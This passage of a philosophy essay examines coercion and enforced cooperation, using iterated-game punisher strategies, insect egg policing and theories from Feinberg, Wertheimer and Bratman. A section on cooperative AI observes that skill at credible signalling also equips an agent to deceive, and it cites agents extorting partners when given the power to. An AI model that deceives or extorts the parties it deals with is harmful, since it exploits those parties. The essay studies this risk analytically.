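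Joel Feinberg's account, in contrast, depends on how much pressure a proposal puts on someone, not on rights or baselines. We can measure the pressure roughly by what the player loses if it defects from the start, at δ = 0.9. The loss is 4 points a round with the 6-point fine, 1.6 with grim trigger and only 0.18 with the alternating punisher. So grim trigger, which offers an equal split, exerts about nine times as much pressure as the alternating punisher, which exploits the player. The player has less to lose with the alternating punisher because that punisher already keeps nearly everything the player might have been afraid of losing. Pressure may measure how firmly the punisher controls the player's choice, but it is a poor guide to whether the player has a complaint.

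Wertheimer's approach has the opposite weakness. If only wrongful threats coerce, then a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" doesn't coerce the gunman, because the threat is legitimate. Yet the officer does seem to coerce him. We also have to decide whether the punisher's threat is wrongful before we can call it coercive, so coercion can't be our reason for thinking the threat is wrongful.

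His defenders can answer that people use the word "coercion" for different purposes. Kiener explains that some philosophers separate coercion that makes interference wrongful from coercion that reduces blame and coercion that invalidates consent. Threatening to break someone's window may wrong them, but it wouldn't excuse them for killing somebody. Wertheimer himself accepted that different purposes call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

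The legitimacy of a threat hardly matters when we are judging how much credit a cooperator deserves. A driver who slows down only because of a speed camera shows no more concern for pedestrians if the camera is lawful than if it isn't. We need to know whether the threat is legitimate to decide whether the player has a complaint against the punisher, but not to decide whether the threat explains the player's cooperation.

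### Acting together

Michael Bratman sets a much higher standard in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). He says people engage in shared cooperative activity only if each responds to the other's intentions and actions, is committed to the joint activity itself, and is committed to helping the other play their part. Coerced participation doesn't qualify, though Bratman allows that some coerced activities might still be shared and intentional in a weaker sense.

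Two players who cooperate in every round may satisfy none of these conditions. An AllC player doesn't respond to its co-player. Ben responds, but he is committed to his own score and would defect as soon as defecting raised it. A grim trigger player responds to the other player's moves and may even want the arrangement to last, but doesn't help a partner who defects by mistake. A player using a forgiving version of tit-for-tat comes closer to meeting the conditions.

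This standard excludes much of what we ordinarily call cooperation. Two traders who exchange goods every week for profit may have no commitment to help each other, but it would be strange to say that they never cooperate. Bratman was describing one demanding kind of joint activity, though, and didn't have to cover every use of the word. His conditions show what is missing when two people merely make matching moves, but not that the traders are doing something wrong.

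### Enforced cooperation in biology

Biologists need a definition of cooperation that works for animals, plants and microbes, whose intentions they can't examine. In *Social semantics* (2007), Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner define a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental benefits. For example, elephant dung feeds beetles, but that isn't why elephants evolved to produce it.

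Under this definition, a strategy can count as cooperation even if the other player threatens to punish defection. Always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player benefits that player, and the cooperator does well because the tit-for-tat player returns the benefit. A strategy that spread for this reason would therefore count as cooperation. It would be mutually beneficial rather than altruistic, because both players gain.

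Among honeybees and wasps, enforcement can extend to workers eating each other's eggs, which biologists call policing. Workers in many species can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half of her genes with her own son and only a quarter with a son of the queen, so she benefits genetically from laying her own eggs. Whether she also benefits from other workers laying eggs depends on how many males the queen mated with. With one mate, she is more closely related to a sister's son (0.375) than to the queen's son (0.25). With many, most other workers are her half-sisters, and her relatedness to their sons falls towards 0.125. It then benefits her to eat their eggs and leave the queen's alone.

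Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006). They measured how effective policing was by how much more likely worker-laid eggs were to be killed than queen-laid eggs, and worker selfishness by the share of workers with active ovaries. Fewer workers tried to reproduce in species with more effective policing. In honeybee colonies with a queen, where hardly any worker-laid eggs survive, fewer than one worker in a thousand has active ovaries.

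If kinship explained the workers' restraint, we would expect the most restraint in colonies whose workers were most closely related. In colonies with a queen, closer relatedness went with less restraint, but it went with more restraint once the queen was gone and policing had broken down. Losing the queen is a natural version of the test in which we remove the punishment and see who still cooperates. The sample is only ten species, and other differences between them could have affected the results, but the two patterns together are hard to explain without enforcement.

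Wenseleers and Ratnieks call the workers' restraint altruism, and it does benefit the colony. But a worker whose eggs have almost no chance of surviving gives up very little by not laying them, much like an AllC player who doesn't defect against grim trigger. Under the biological definition, enforced help can still be cooperation, but that definition isn't meant to determine whether the helper deserves credit. The workers also don't receive threats in Nozick's sense.

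### When the same ability serves both

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, define coercion as trying to get something from another "through threats or the use of force". The ability to make believable commitments helps a player keep promises and also carry out threats. The paper treats this overlap as a risk of building AI systems that are good at cooperating. Understanding another agent's aims helps a player find a deal, but also a weak spot. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages and send believable ones also learns much of what it needs to deceive.

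Grim trigger and the alternating punisher both commit to defecting forever after the other player defects once. Grim trigger uses this threat to secure an equal split, while the alternating punisher uses it to take most of the gains. Both would score the same on a test of whether an agent can commit to punishment.

Dafoe and colleagues also note that cooperation often depends on coercion, as when two parties sign a contract that exposes each to a penalty. They still expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability to do more good than harm. They reason that improvements in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everybody gets them, as when two chess players both train, while improvements in cooperation add up. That argument works only if the improvements are roughly equal. In an experiment where only some players could replace their partners, nearly half of those players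 used that power to extort.

They suggest looking for abilities that favour cooperation over coercion, and ask whether joint commitments might be safer than unilateral ones. Suppose, for example, that both players agree beforehand to a 6-point fine for defecting. Each can now count on the other to cooperate, so each player's payoff rises from 1 to 3, even if they play only once. If one player imposes the fine alone, it can use the same 6 points to make the other cooperate while it defects. Joint agreement gives each side a chance to refuse one-sided terms, although a desperate player may accept them anyway.

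Being liable to punishment can therefore be an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about criminal law, which gives others a reason to trust us, and about enforceable contracts, which let us make deals that nobody would otherwise risk.

Eric Drexler goes further and defends pressure itself, if it pushes the other side towards an outcome that is better for both. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he considers two great powers in an AI arms race. In his illustrative payoffs, each gets 95 if both choose defensive security. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both pursue domination, each faces a gamble between those extremes. He argues that governments may miss the option of defensive security because of ignorance, institutional habit or distrust, and that a rival could legitimately press them to take it.

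Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A warning describes what the speaker would have reason to do anyway, so it tends to be more believable and less provocative than a threat. If one side refuses mutual security, the other will naturally build up its forces, and it can warn of this without inventing a penalty. He also says the other side should be welcome to apply the same pressure in return.

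But "better for both" is a weak condition. The alternating punisher could use the same defense, because 1.5 is better than 1, and so could anyone enforcing a bargain that the folk theorem allows. Drexler's example looks benign because its cooperative outcome is both equal and beneficial, and because either side can press for it. His case gives much more support to a punisher who insists on equal cooperation than to one who insists on whatever the other side will accept. It also assumes that the pressing side has judged the other's interests correctly, and Drexler admits that his payoffs may underrate how much a state values crushing an adversary.

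### Judging the player and the punisher separately

Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts of coercion that focus on the coerced person's situation from those that focus on the coercer. Whether the player was coerced and whether the punisher behaved cooperatively are separate questions that require different evidence and can have different answers.

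The fining punisher doesn't coerce Ada, because she would have cooperated without the fine. But it treated her exactly as it would have treated Ben, and its conduct is no better because she didn't need threatening. Kiener describes a robbery victim who believes the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Most philosophers would say the robber hasn't coerced the victim, but nobody would think better of the robber for that. For this reason, some writers reserve "coercion" for threats that succeed and call the attempt "coercive".

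A punisher can also control a player's choice and still be a good partner. Ben's cooperation with tit-for-tat doesn't show that he is generous, but tit-for-tat has cooperated in every round, required no more cooperation than it gave, and would cooperate again if he defected and then went back to cooperating. Grim trigger has the same equal terms, but it never cooperates again after a defection. The alternating punisher requires more cooperation than it gives, which counts against it whether or not we call its demand coercive.

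When the punisher uses fines, we also have to ask whether the co-player can fine it back. *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett, 2024) argues that coercion is wrong because it subordinates its victims, putting them under someone else's power. Two grim trigger players have equal power over each other, so neither subordinates the other. A player who can fine without being fined does have the other player under its power, even if it uses that power only to secure an equal split. The co-player earns 3 a round in both cases, but under a one-sided fine this lasts only as long as the punisher chooses to be fair.
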